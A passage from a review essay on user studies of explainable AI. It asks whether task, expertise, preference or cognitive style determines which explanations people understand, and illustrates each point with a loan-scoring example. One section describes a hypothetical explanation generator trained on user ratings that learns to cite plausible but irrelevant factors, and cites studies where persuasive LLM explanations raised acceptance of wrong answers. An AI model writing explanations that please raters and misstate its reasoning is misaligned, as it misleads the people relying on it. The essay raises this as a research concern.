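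Cau and Spano first looked at the 1,066 decisions in which the AI was right. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 2.83, and a local explanation multiplied them by 1.46 (p = 0.03). They describe the second effect as a gain of about 6%, but their coefficients imply a somewhat larger one, from 49% correct with the model-centric explanation to 59% with the local one when confidence was low, and from 73% to 81% when it was high.

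These figures pool loans and hiring. Cau and Spano do not report whether local explanations helped more in one task than in the other, so we cannot tell from the study whether the best explanation depends on the task. The explanations also differed between the experiments. The model-centric explanation summarised the model's behaviour in the hiring experiment, but in the loan experiment it was an Anchor rule, a set of if-then conditions that is enough to fix the prediction for similar cases. The loan experiment therefore compared feature-based with rule-based explanations, both about a single application. If the two tasks had given different results, the rules could have been the cause.

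Cau and Spano also examined over-reliance in the 133 decisions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. They split participants by need for cognition, a person's tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Participants low in need for cognition copied the AI's mistakes less often with local explanations than with model-centric ones, and participants high in it showed the opposite pattern. This crossover interaction is fragile because the four groups average only about 33 decisions each and the result only just reaches the usual significance threshold (p = 0.041).

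The size of the effect is also unclear. Cau and Spano write in their text that local explanations reduced how often people copied mistakes from about 28% to 11% in the low group and raised it from 17% to about 24% in the high group. The coefficients in their table imply changes in the same directions but at much higher rates, with a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. The table labels its baseline as hiring, so the percentages in the text may describe loans or a mixture of the two tasks. If so, people copied mistakes much more often in hiring than in lending, and the task mattered more than either the explanation or the person. Cau and Spano report no figure that would confirm this.

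*User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations* (Tran, Felfernig and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people look at explanations at all. Its 553 participants, nearly all students, each used a system that recommended a restaurant, a short tour, or a home for the next couple of years. Tran and colleagues chose these to represent decisions of low, medium and high importance. After seeing the recommendation, participants could click a button such as "Why this restaurant?" or ignore it. Those who clicked saw one of three types of explanation: predicted ratings of similar items, features shared with an item they had picked earlier, or a comparison of the recommended item with their stated criteria.

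Between 56% and 71% of participants looked, depending on the domain and the type of explanation. The domain made no detectable difference to whether they looked (p = 0.66), and the association between the two was 0.034 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

Tran and colleagues found no significant link in any of the three domains between how people rated a recommendation and whether they opened its explanation. They nevertheless see a pattern, though it could easily be chance. Among people who rated a recommended home 2 out of 5, 79% opened the explanation, compared with 61% of those who rated it 5. For restaurants the order was reversed, at 53% and 64%. The researchers advise designers to expect dissatisfied users to seek explanations when a decision is important.

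### Do tasks matter more than people?

Tran and colleagues also tested whether two personal characteristics were associated with looking at the explanation. Within each domain, the association was between 0.010 and 0.034 for being Vietnamese or European, and between 0.015 and 0.078 for gender. None of these was significant either. Going by this study, differences between tasks are roughly as small as differences between groups of people.

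Gender and nationality are poor proxies for what people know or how they think, though. Roughly four in ten participants ignored the explanation instead of opening it, and neither domain, gender nor nationality accounts for the difference. Each participant made the choice only once, so those who ignored the explanation may include both people who never look at explanations and people who were in a hurry that day.

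The other studies compare the effects of task and person even less. Cau and Spano had different people in each task. Burgath and colleagues had the same people in both, and the number of needs doubled from one program to the other, but they do not report how much the 13 employees differed from one another. Jin and colleagues have published each participant's choices, so someone could check how often two people with the same goal picked different cards, although some goals were paired with only one task, which would make this harder to interpret. Purpose seems to strongly influence what information people ask for, since their choice of cards shifted clearly with the goal. But none of these studies can show whether the task or the person matters more in determining which explanation leads to better understanding or decisions.

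To find out whether explanation needs depend on the task or the person, researchers could have each person do several tasks with several explanations, more than once. Suppose two loan officers each predict the model's score for new applicants, then find a change that would get a refused applicant the loan. The researchers compare how well each officer does with a counterfactual and with a feature-based explanation. If both officers do 20 points worse with the counterfactual on the first task and 20 points better on the second, the lender should choose the explanation by task. If one officer does 20 points worse with it on both tasks and the other does 20 points better on both, the lender should choose by person. The average difference is zero in either case, so researchers who pooled the officers and the tasks would conclude that the choice of explanation makes no difference.

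## How does prior knowledge change what people understand?

The refused applicant's SHAP breakdown starts at the average score of 7, takes off 2 for her income and 3 for her missed payments, and ends at 2. To understand it, she needs at least four kinds of knowledge, which researchers often treat as a single quantity, "expertise". She needs to know enough about machine learning to realise that SHAP measures from the average applicant, or she may think she would have scored higher with no income at all. She needs to know enough about lending to see why missed payments worry lenders. She has to read numbers and charts well enough to see that the two amounts account for the whole drop from 7 to 2. And she has to know what the features mean, such as what counts as a missed payment.

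This knowledge can also mislead people. A loan officer who knows that savings help borrowers repay may assume that the score counts savings, when it ignores them. A data scientist used to complex models may look for an interaction between income and missed payments that this score doesn't have. A reader who is good with numbers may assume that a score with two decimal places is accurate. Familiar features carry a risk too, because an applicant who reads "missed payments" will assume that she knows what it means, whereas she would probably ask about "DTI" if she had never heard of it.

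### Charts, text and expertise

Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, compared experts with lay users in two rounds. They first tested how well each group understood visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions, and how easy they found each form to use. The groups differed strongly, and lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood them significantly less well than the text. To try to narrow this gap, the researchers then combined the chart with text. People, especially lay users, understood this hybrid better than the chart alone and did not find it harder to use.

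This is a reason for lenders to add text to their charts. But the comparison doesn't show whether the lay users lacked knowledge of models or experience with charts, since people who work with models have usually read many more charts than lay users have.

Some charts take more knowledge to read than others. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that the more advanced SHAP charts convey more than a standard bar chart but may be less simple. A bar chart would show the applicant a bar for −2 and a bar for −3. A waterfall chart would step down from 7 to 5 and then to 2, so she could see that the amounts add up if she knew to read it as a running total.

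*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) compares text, SHAP charts and network graphs as explanations of recommendations. Participants with high expertise did better on objective understanding when they had text. This is compatible with the earlier finding that lay users did better with text than with visual explanations, although the paper contrasts the two, because text may work best for both groups. The researchers designed their graph for people with various levels of expertise, but it did not receive significantly higher ratings. They suggest that people with moderate expertise may have trusted the graphs too readily, or that experts may have over-analysed them. The study does not settle which explanation is correct.

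### Faith in numbers

In an experiment reported in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), people with and without a background in AI watched three robots fetch food for stranded space explorers across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made the same moves, and all reached the food. They differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons for its moves in plain language, one described its moves without giving reasons, and one displayed the numbers that determined its moves.

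Those numbers were Q-values, which the robot learns during training for every action in every situation. After training, it always takes the action with the highest value. If the display showed 4.1 for moving left and 2.7 for waiting, anyone who knew this rule could predict that the robot would move left, but even an AI researcher could not tell from the display that a boulder was coming.

Participants rated the robots' confidence, intelligence, understandability and friendliness, and whether each robot deserved a second chance. They also ranked the robots and explained their choices. People with and without an AI background both placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but those with an AI background were more prone to it. This group tended to associate numbers with logical reasoning and thought they could use them to diagnose the robot, even when they couldn't say what the numbers meant.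 People without an AI background often thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't follow the numbers.

Training in AI therefore did not protect participants from misplaced trust in an explanation, and may have made them more credulous. But Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions rather than decisions. Every robot succeeded, and nobody could follow one into a mistake, so the experiment does not show over-reliance. Knowledge of AI can also make people interpret a performance score more carefully. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork in which business analysts treated a model's accuracy score as an overall grade, while data scientists also considered the types of error behind it.

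### Gist and exact detail

Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people interpret numbers, helps explain how someone can be impressed by a number without understanding what it means. According to the theory, people store what they see in several forms at once. The verbatim form is the exact detail, such as a model's F1 score of 0.66 (a measure of how well it sorts cases). The gist forms are what that detail means to the reader, such as "this model is good enough" or "this one is better than the last". To get from 0.66 to either gist, a reader has to know how hard the task is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

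Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, used the theory to predict who would understand a model's output. They recruited 86 people to try out programs that build machine-learning models automatically. Only 43 finished testing a program, and 38 of these also completed a questionnaire on their traits and skills and rated their own expertise in data science. The questionnaire directly tested numeracy and cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an easy but wrong first answer.

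Participants judged the programs by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I can make sense of what the system's results are saying". Their answers showed that making sense of the results was distinct from being able to explain how the program had produced them, and the two were only weakly correlated (0.33). People who scored one standard deviation higher on the numeracy and reflection tests rated their ability to make sense of the results about half a standard deviation higher. No trait predicted how well people felt they could explain the program's workings. Self-rated expertise in data science did not predict either rating.

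Gleaves and colleagues take this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, reasoning that numerate people can work with exact detail. The support is thin because they did not measure whether anyone remembered the gist or the detail, and their outcome was subjective understanding. They also used a procedure that added and removed predictors until the model fitted the 38 people well, which makes chance findings more likely. How much sense people could make of the results also depended on which program they tested, so a designer may be able to help people who are weak with numbers.

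### Knowing what the features mean

An explanation that lists features is useless to a reader who doesn't know what those features are. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to identify features that readers don't understand before anyone trains a model. A developer gives it to a sample of the intended readers, who rate their agreement with statements about each feature on a five-point scale. Features with high average ratings are better candidates for the model.

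The researchers took their first statements from research on what people want explained and from existing questionnaires. After six experts, five laypeople in two focus groups and 89 people in a pilot study commented on the wording, 28 statements remained. In the main survey, 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending, ranging from "debt" to "neoplasm stage" (how advanced a tumour is). Using data from half of the participants, the researchers grouped statements that people answered in similar ways and dropped those that fitted poorly or repeated others. They then checked whether the same grouping held for the other half.

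This produced an eight-statement scale for numerical features and a nine-statement one for categories. Each scale has two parts, one about the feature itself ("I know what this feature measures") and one about its link to the prediction ("I think that the feature is important for the outcome"). Two parts fitted the answers far better than one. For numerical features, the correlations implied by the two-part grouping typically differed from those in the data by 0.034, compared with 0.185 for a single group. Another common measure of fit did not meet its usual cutoff for the numerical scale, which Rossberg and colleagues attributed to the small number of statements and the form of the data.

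These checks show that the statements are consistent with one another, but not that people who give a feature a high rating know what it means, because nobody tested them on it. The statement "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome", which appears in both final scales, also seems out of place. When a focus group suggested rating the fairness of features, the researchers declined because fairness is a separate matter from understanding. An applicant who knows what a postcode is, and why a lender might use it, could lower its understandability score by objecting to its use.

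A year later, the same team used the scale in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026). They collected about 30 ratings per feature for two datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and one on whether patients smoke. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five that people found easiest to understand among the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine. Accuracy hardly changed in either dataset. Because the team chose the features before training, the simpler explanations still described what the model used.

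Sixty people then saw pairs of explanations and picked the one they understood better. They chose the version with the easier features in 200 of 300 comparisons for smoking and 185 of 300 for the phone company. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, and the easier features raised ratings by only 0.08 points for smoking and 1.03 for the phone company, on a scale from 10 to 50. Neither difference was significant. People differed much more in how generously they rated everything, which accounted for 80% of the remaining variation for smoking and 55% for the phone company. A generous rater may well know more or feel more confident, but we can't tell from her ratings which explanation suits her. Rossberg and colleagues leave testing what people actually comprehend to future research.

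### Models that match concepts people already have

A reader can know every feature and still not understand how a model uses them. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that people can predict an algorithm of any complexity if and only if it meets three conditions.

The algorithm has to be available, meaning that its concept comes readily to mind when people see what it does. People expect a social media feed to favour popular posts, but few would think of counting commas. It also has to be compact, meaning that a person can hold its behaviour in mind as one idea. People can do this with "most likes" but not with "likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views". Finally, it has to be aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Someone who knows that a feed favours funny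 posts will still predict it badly if the model rates different posts as funny than she does. Popowski and colleagues derive these conditions from three steps in forming a mental model of a system: recognising what it responds to, combining this into one picture, and using the picture to predict.

They tested the account on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts, with about 50 people per algorithm. Each participant studied a feed for at least a minute without any description of how the algorithm had ranked it. Participants then predicted which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, for ten pairs with feedback and thirty without. This task is a form of forward simulation, and guessing gives 50%. People averaged 85% for the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest. They scored 79.6% on the hardest algorithm that met all three and 61.6% on the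 easiest of the others.

People sometimes understood a complex algorithm better than a simple one. They did well when a language model ranked posts by writing quality, and badly when a simple count ranked them by first-person pronouns. The hard part was working out what the algorithm ranked by, since people who described it exactly then predicted its output with 97.5% accuracy. When people couldn't work it out, they fell back on what they expected of social media. Of those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% thought it used them.

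Some people predicted well with the wrong idea, as happened in Baer and colleagues' experiment with jagged curves. In the pronoun group, two people scored almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old. In an earlier run of the study, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views better than they should have under the theory. Popowski and colleagues found that many of these people had used other cues that happened to give the same order, and that accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without this overlap. They then repeated the study with about twice as many algorithms but left that one out. Their explanation is convincing, but the omission meant that the theory's main test lacked a case that had counted against it.

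The alignment condition is also less informative than the other two, because Popowski and colleagues made some algorithms unaligned by randomly shuffling part of the ranking, and nobody can predict a random shuffle. In the availability and compactness conditions, a person who knew the rule could have followed it. However, the researchers picked clear examples of each condition and always paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, while real feeds contain many closer calls.

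All three conditions depend on the user. Popowski and colleagues cite a classic study in which expert chess players could rebuild a board after a brief look because they saw groups of pieces where novices saw single ones. Similarly, a doctor may see one disorder where a patient sees five unrelated symptoms, so a model that tracks the disorder would be compact only for the doctor. The theory therefore predicts that expertise helps when the expert has a concept that matches the model's. Expertise could hurt when the expert's concept is more refined than the model's, as when an editor applies a stricter standard for good writing than the language model does. Neither prediction has been tested yet, because the researchers classified the algorithms for the US population in general and did not compare experts with novices.

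### Why the findings on expertise disagree

Expertise was associated with better understanding in some of these studies, made no detectable difference in others, and in the robot experiment was associated with more misplaced faith. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert tested whether people understood an explanation correctly, whereas Ehsan and colleagues asked what people thought of a robot. A data scientist could understand an explanation better than a lay user and still be more easily impressed by numbers.

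Another part probably comes from how researchers decide who is an expert. Gleaves and colleagues found that self-rated expertise in data science grouped with self-rated numeracy, while tests of numeracy formed a separate group. The two groups correlated at only 0.37. The researchers conclude that their expertise scale may measure confidence more than skill.

Crude self-ratings of expertise can hide a real effect. Suppose true experts average 80 on a test of understanding and everyone else averages 60. If 70% of self-declared experts and 30% of the other participants are true experts, the two groups will average 74 and 66. The 20-point gap shrinks to 8, which a study with 38 participants could easily miss. Self-ratings can also create a false effect when people rate both their expertise and their understanding, because confident people will tend to rate themselves high on both. Gleaves and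 colleagues did not find this pattern, but their sample is too small to rule it out.

The task matters as well, because prior knowledge helps only if the explanation leaves something for the reader to fill in. Readers need a lot of background to understand a credit rule that begins with "checking account at or below 0.16", whereas an officer and an applicant might understand "You missed two payments" equally well. In the robot experiment, people could use their knowledge of AI to understand what a Q-value was, but not to work out the reasons that the numbers left out. A study that finds no effect of expertise may have tested a kind of knowledge that its task did not require.

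If a lender finds that applicants don't know what counts as a missed payment, it can print the definition for everyone, and its officers will lose a few seconds reading it. Separate versions for novices and experts make sense only if the additions that help novices get in the experts' way. The hybrid explanations of 2021 suggest that they don't have to, since adding text to the chart did not make it harder to use.

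## Do people understand best the explanations they prefer?

In a 2021 study, lay users who preferred charts understood text better, so a lender that chose explanations by its applicants' preferences could give them the less useful kind. Relying on preferences is tempting because they are quicker to measure than understanding. An applicant can rate an explanation in seconds, while a test of objective understanding takes much longer to write and to complete. The lender could even infer an applicant's preferences from clicks, without asking.

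### How choices reveal preferences

The simplest way to measure preference is to ask people to rate an explanation, for example from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Rossberg and colleagues found that some people rate everything generously, so researchers often ask people to rank explanations or choose between two instead. Others ask people to make trade-offs. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes a slider on which participants traded an AI's accuracy against how well people could understand it.

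Asking people for their reasons is less reliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with.

Conjoint analysis avoids this problem by inferring people's reasons from their choices. People choose between products that differ in several attributes at once, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute contributed to the choice, which researchers call its part-worth. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening*, for instance, varied the provider, cost and waiting time of a screening. The method comes from marketing, and *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) notes that many groups studying how people use computers have yet to adopt it as a default.

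Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, treated explanations as the product and varied their format, their length (three or six features) and how concrete the features were. The format was either a counterfactual or a feature-based explanation, which ranks features by importance. A one-sided ranking lists only the features that favoured the decision, while a two-sided one also lists those that counted against it.

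In one question, a woman called Vero sees an online advert, and respondents pick the explanation they would prefer in her place. The first is a counterfactual that mentions three categories of website, such as "fashion". The second is a one-sided ranking of six particular websites, such as "fashionata.com". If most people pick the ranking, the researchers can't yet tell whether they liked its format, its length or the named sites. They need more questions that combine the attributes differently. From 216 people's choices about adverts, they estimated these average part-worths:

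| Attribute | Part-worths |
|---|---|
| Format | Counterfactual −0.437, one-sided ranking 0.765, two-sided ranking −0.328 |
| Length | Three features −0.324, six features 0.324 |
| Concreteness | Named websites −0.174, categories 0.174 |

An explanation's total value is the sum of its part-worths. The counterfactual gets −0.437 − 0.324 + 0.174 = −0.587, and the ranking gets 0.765 + 0.324 − 0.174 = 0.915. If d is the difference between them, here 1.502, the model gives the probability of choosing the ranking as

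e^d / (1 + e^d),

which is 82%.

Now suppose the two explanations swap lengths, so that the counterfactual has six features and the ranking three. The difference drops to 0.206 and the probability to 55%. Only length has changed, so the drop shows how much it matters. The researchers work in the other direction, from the shares to the part-worths. Shares of 82% and 55% correspond to differences of about 1.5 and 0.2, which are 1.3 apart. Because one explanation gains three features and the other loses three, this gap is twice the effect of changing one explanation's length. Six features are therefore worth about 0.65 more than three, which matches the table.

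Each person answered only six questions about adverts, so an estimate for one individual depends heavily on everyone else's answers. A lender that wanted to personalise its explanations this way would need each applicant to make many more choices.

### What people say they want

The same 216 people also chose between explanations of refused loans and had no clear favourite format. Ramon and colleagues then asked 960 others about loans that a lender had approved or refused. For refused loans, people again liked the formats about equally. For approved loans, they clearly disliked counterfactuals, with part-worths of −0.92 for a small loan and −1.00 for a mortgage. This dislike makes sense, since someone who has been given a loan has little use for knowing what would have led the lender to refuse it. People may also have disliked the counterfactuals because they were worded as double negatives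 and lacked the numbers that the rankings had.

People generally preferred six features to three, so they did not simply want the shortest explanation. Longer lists, which the study didn't test, might have been less popular. People preferred concrete features for loans and categories for adverts.

Individuals differed most consistently in how much they valued concreteness. People who did better on a three-question test of cognitive reflection cared more about concrete features in loan explanations. If two explanations of a refused loan differed only in concreteness, the first study's estimates imply that someone who scored one standard deviation above average would choose the concrete one about 75% of the time, compared with about 57% for someone one standard deviation below. Both would choose the concrete version more often than not, so the lender could give it to everyone. Respondents were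 choosing for a fictional customer, which may have hidden some of the differences between them.

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, looked at context and individual traits together. Their 698 participants each read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a delayed car journey, a good or bad medical result, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations: a full list of causes, a counterfactual, a comparison with someone who had the opposite outcome, a comparison with the person's own past, and two comparisons with people who had the same outcome, one brief and one thorough.

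Overall, people liked the complete explanation best and found it the most detailed, understandable, useful and trustworthy, although they had more trouble picking out the important points in it than in four of the others. For the refused loan, however, people most liked the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. For the delayed journey, the comparison with the driver's usual trip did about as well as the complete explanation.

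In written comments, 14 people disliked any comparison with other people, while 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves. Another 135 judged explanations by whether they mentioned the right features. In the loan scenario, some were sure that income or employment determined the decision ("income matters"), although all they knew about the model came from the explanations.

The effects of individual traits were small. Ahn and Alikhani fitted a model in which traits influence how people approach a decision, which in turn influences how they value explanations. Men were somewhat more likely to describe themselves as rational decision-makers (0.19, where 0 means no link), and people who did so felt they had more opportunity to weigh the information (0.12). The indirect effect of gender on that feeling is the product of the two, about 0.02. An earlier study of a system that plans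 sequences of actions, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), found a clear order of preference among types of explanation but no significant link with demographics.

The strongest influence on preference in the model was how much people felt an explanation helped them understand the decision. This is close to saying that people like explanations they feel they understand. Ahn and Alikhani acknowledge that they did not test whether people actually understood more.

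Some people may prefer no explanation. In a workshop paper, *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed 225 people blurred photographs that a simulated AI had labelled. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." Another saw an empty reason ("because it looks like a trophy"), and a third saw a real one, which mentioned a gold cup and a white base. People high in neuroticism or uncomfortable with technology agreed with the AI more when it gave no reason. The researchers conclude that designers should not show explanations to such people.

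The study measured agreement, so that conclusion does not follow. The AI mislabelled one photograph in five, and the analysis did not separate right labels from wrong ones. If the AI called a trophy a medal "because it is circular, gold, and hanging from a ribbon", someone who saw no ribbon would have good reason to agree less, and the explanation would have helped her. Each person also saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could say which kind they preferred.

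### Liking and performance

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's preferences with their performance in two online experiments. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. It explained its judgements with either four similar meals (an example-based explanation) or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people who knew the true fat content predicted what the AI would decide. This is forward simulation, which the researchers call a proxy task because nobody does it for its own sake. In the second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with each kind of explanation in turn.

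| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred when judging meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two tasks. When people judged meals themselves, most preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more, but it also led them to follow the AI's mistakes more often. Total accuracy hardly differed because the AI was usually right. Forward simulation did not reveal this over-reliance either, so even an objective test can mislead if it requires something people won't do in practice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

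The researchers suspect that the reversal comes from effort. People predicting the AI had to work through the explanation, so they liked the easier one. People judging meals could skip the explanation, and the list may have looked competent at a glance. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking made them pay attention.

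These are averages, and personalisation depends on individuals. The people who preferred the list could have done better with it, but this is unlikely given the average advantage of 15 points for the similar meals. If the 63% who preferred the list had caught 5 points more of the AI's mistakes with it, the other 37% would have had to catch about 49 points more with the similar meals. The researchers do not report each person's preference alongside their results, so this possibility cannot be ruled out.

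### Feeling and knowing

People can also feel that they understand an explanation without liking it. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo et al., 2024) reports both felt and tested understanding for 149 people who had used an AI that flags toxic comments. The correlation between the two was 0.014. With a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.15 and 0.17, so the result is consistent with a weak link but not a strong one. Trust correlated with felt understanding (0.204) but hardly at all with tested understanding (0.029).

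The near-zero correlation compares people with one another. Those who felt they understood the AI better did not tend to understand it better. But a lender choosing between two explanations for one applicant needs to know whether she feels more sure after the one that teaches her more. Felt understanding could still help the lender choose, even if some applicants are always confident and others never are. Nimmo and colleagues also measured felt understanding with a single five-point question, which is crude and tends to weaken any correlation.

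Studies that vary the explanation have mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with empty ones like "because it looks like a trophy". People performed better with the explanations they could act on but were just as satisfied with the empty ones. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest well, but tended to misjudge what these explanations left out. The loan applicant made this mistake when she concluded from a clear counterfactual that her brother would get a loan.

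Rong and colleagues describe a study in which readable models improved people's objective understanding without making them feel that they understood more. But in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations of its own answers became both more confident and more accurate in predicting how a model would answer altered questions.

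The largest recent result concerns only how well people felt they understood a model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained a model's predictions, including SHAP and LIME charts. Participants saw each chart once on its own and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Felt understanding rose for all seven charts.

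Part of this gain may be real, since the 2021 experiment found that adding text to charts improved tested understanding. But Truss and colleagues did not test anyone's understanding, and they raise the possibility that fluent text created an illusion of it. They also instructed the language model to mention any improvements in accuracy that the source study reported. One chart highlighted a suspected fault on a circuit board, and its text ended with the statement that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a reason to trust the system, but it does not explain how the system found the fault. Felt understanding rose by 0.53 points for this chart, more than for any other, although people had also found it hard to understand without text, which left more room for improvement.

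The increase in felt understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. Since both were ratings of the same page, a better overall impression could have raised them together. Participants who rated the texts as more helpful did not gain more felt understanding (correlation of −0.01), so even two subjective measures can be uncorrelated.

### Learning from what people like

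These gaps matter more when a system learns from preferences. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding the answers that people, or a second model in their place, rate more highly. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that these raters see only the text, so they cannot tell whether an explanation matches how the model being trained reached its decision.

Suppose the lender trains a program to write explanations that applicants rate highly. Many applicants believe that income decides loans, as some of Ahn and Alikhani's participants did, so they give better ratings to explanations that mention it. The program learns to put income first, even for an applicant with a good income who was refused because of missed payments. Ratings rise and applicants feel that they understand, but they know less about the score than before, even if nobody at the lender intended this.

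Experiments with language models show a similar but weaker effect. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and, by the study's figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, they accepted 75% and 58%. With arguments for and against, they accepted 68% and 47%. Only the two-sided version led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, and the five-point rise in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations increased reliance on an AI's predictions without improving the average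 accuracy of people's decisions.

A program's success at matching preferences is therefore weak evidence that it explains well. Vineis and colleagues report that readers' descriptions of their system's texts agreed closely with the intended style, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78. This shows that the system can write in a requested style, which is useful, but a reader might get exactly the style she asked for and still misunderstand the model.

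Developers can change what they reward. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) ranks possible explanations of an image classifier's output by

fidelity + α × (probability that the listener infers the model's prediction),

where α sets how much the listener counts. The second part rewards explanations that let a particular listener work out the prediction, whether or not she likes them. The first part keeps the explanation tied to facts such as the image's caption. However, a description can be true of the image and still omit what the classifier relied on, so this kind of fidelity would not stop the lender's program from citing an applicant's real but irrelevant income.

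A good reason to consider preferences anyway is that people learn nothing from an explanation they don't read. Roughly four in ten of Tran and colleagues' participants never opened theirs. Suppose applicants who skip the explanation score 40 on a test about the loan model. Those who read a thorough explanation score 80, but only half read it, so the average is 60. Those who read a more appealing one score only 70, but nine in ten read it, so the average is 67. The lender should choose the appealing one, although the thorough one would produce higher scores in a laboratory test that made everyone read both.

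Nimmo and colleagues' data offer some support, since people who engaged more with the explanations scored slightly better on the test of understanding (a correlation of 0.194). But these people may simply have been more careful throughout, and the study did not measure whether they liked the explanations more. The argument justifies following people's preferences only if they are also more likely to read the explanations they prefer, and the people judging meals may have preferred the ingredient list because they could skip it. The lender can allow for both possibilities by first testing which explanations work under realistic conditions, with applicants free to ignore them, and then letting each applicant choose among those that work.

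## Does cognitive style determine which explanations people understand?

A person's preference for one explanation may not last beyond the page that prompted it, and it is a poor guide to what they understand. Some researchers have therefore studied cognitive style, a person's habitual way of taking in and processing information, which is more stable. If cognitive style determined which explanations an applicant understood, the lender could give her a short questionnaire once and use the result for every decision it later explained to her.

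### How style differs from ability and motivation

Cognitive style is how someone goes about a task, while ability is how well she can do it and motivation is how much effort she is willing to make. More ability is nearly always better. Reading ability, for example, should help with almost any explanation that contains text. But neither end of a style has a general advantage. A loan officer who trusts her first impression may do well when she has thirty seconds per file, and badly when the important fact is on page six. If styles work like this, each one should help with some explanations and get in the way with others, a pattern called a crossover interaction.

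In a 2007 review, the psychologist Maria Kozhevnikov treated cognitive styles as consistent patterns in how people acquire and process information. Of the many styles psychologists have proposed, researchers who study explanations have borrowed two contrasts. The first is between rational people, who work through the facts step by step, and intuitive people, who go by an overall impression. The second is between visual people, who tend to think in pictures, and verbal people, who tend to think in words. Some researchers also class need for cognition as a style, although it is closer to motivation.

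Researchers usually measure cognitive style by asking people to describe themselves. Hamilton and colleagues published a scale for the rational and intuitive styles in 2016. Five statements cover rational habits such as gathering facts and weighing alternatives before deciding, and five cover relying on hunches and first impressions. People rate how much they agree with each statement, and each style is scored separately, so someone can score high or low on both.

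Scoring rational and intuitive styles separately makes it awkward to sort people into two groups. Suppose one loan officer averages 4.2 out of 5 on the rational statements and 3.8 on the intuitive ones, while her colleague averages 2.5 and 3.0. If researchers classify each person by the higher score, the first officer counts as rational and her colleague as intuitive. An explanation chosen for "intuitive people" would then go to the colleague, even though the first officer relies more on intuition.

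### Rational and intuitive readers

In *The Role of Cognitive Styles for Explainable AI*, Riefle, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) expected example-based explanations to suit intuitive people, and rules and feature-based explanations to suit rational ones. With the loan score, for example, an intuitive reader can look at three earlier applicants and get a feeling for who is refused, while a rational reader would prefer the condition "two or more missed payments and an income below 55,000", which she can check one part at a time.

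The researchers first ran the experiment in 2022 with 30 people. Each participant saw a model that predicted which customers would leave a company, and one kind of explanation. They then answered questions that tested their understanding of the model and rated how well they understood it. Only 7 of the 30 counted as intuitive, and dividing people by both style and explanation left between 2 and 8 in each group.

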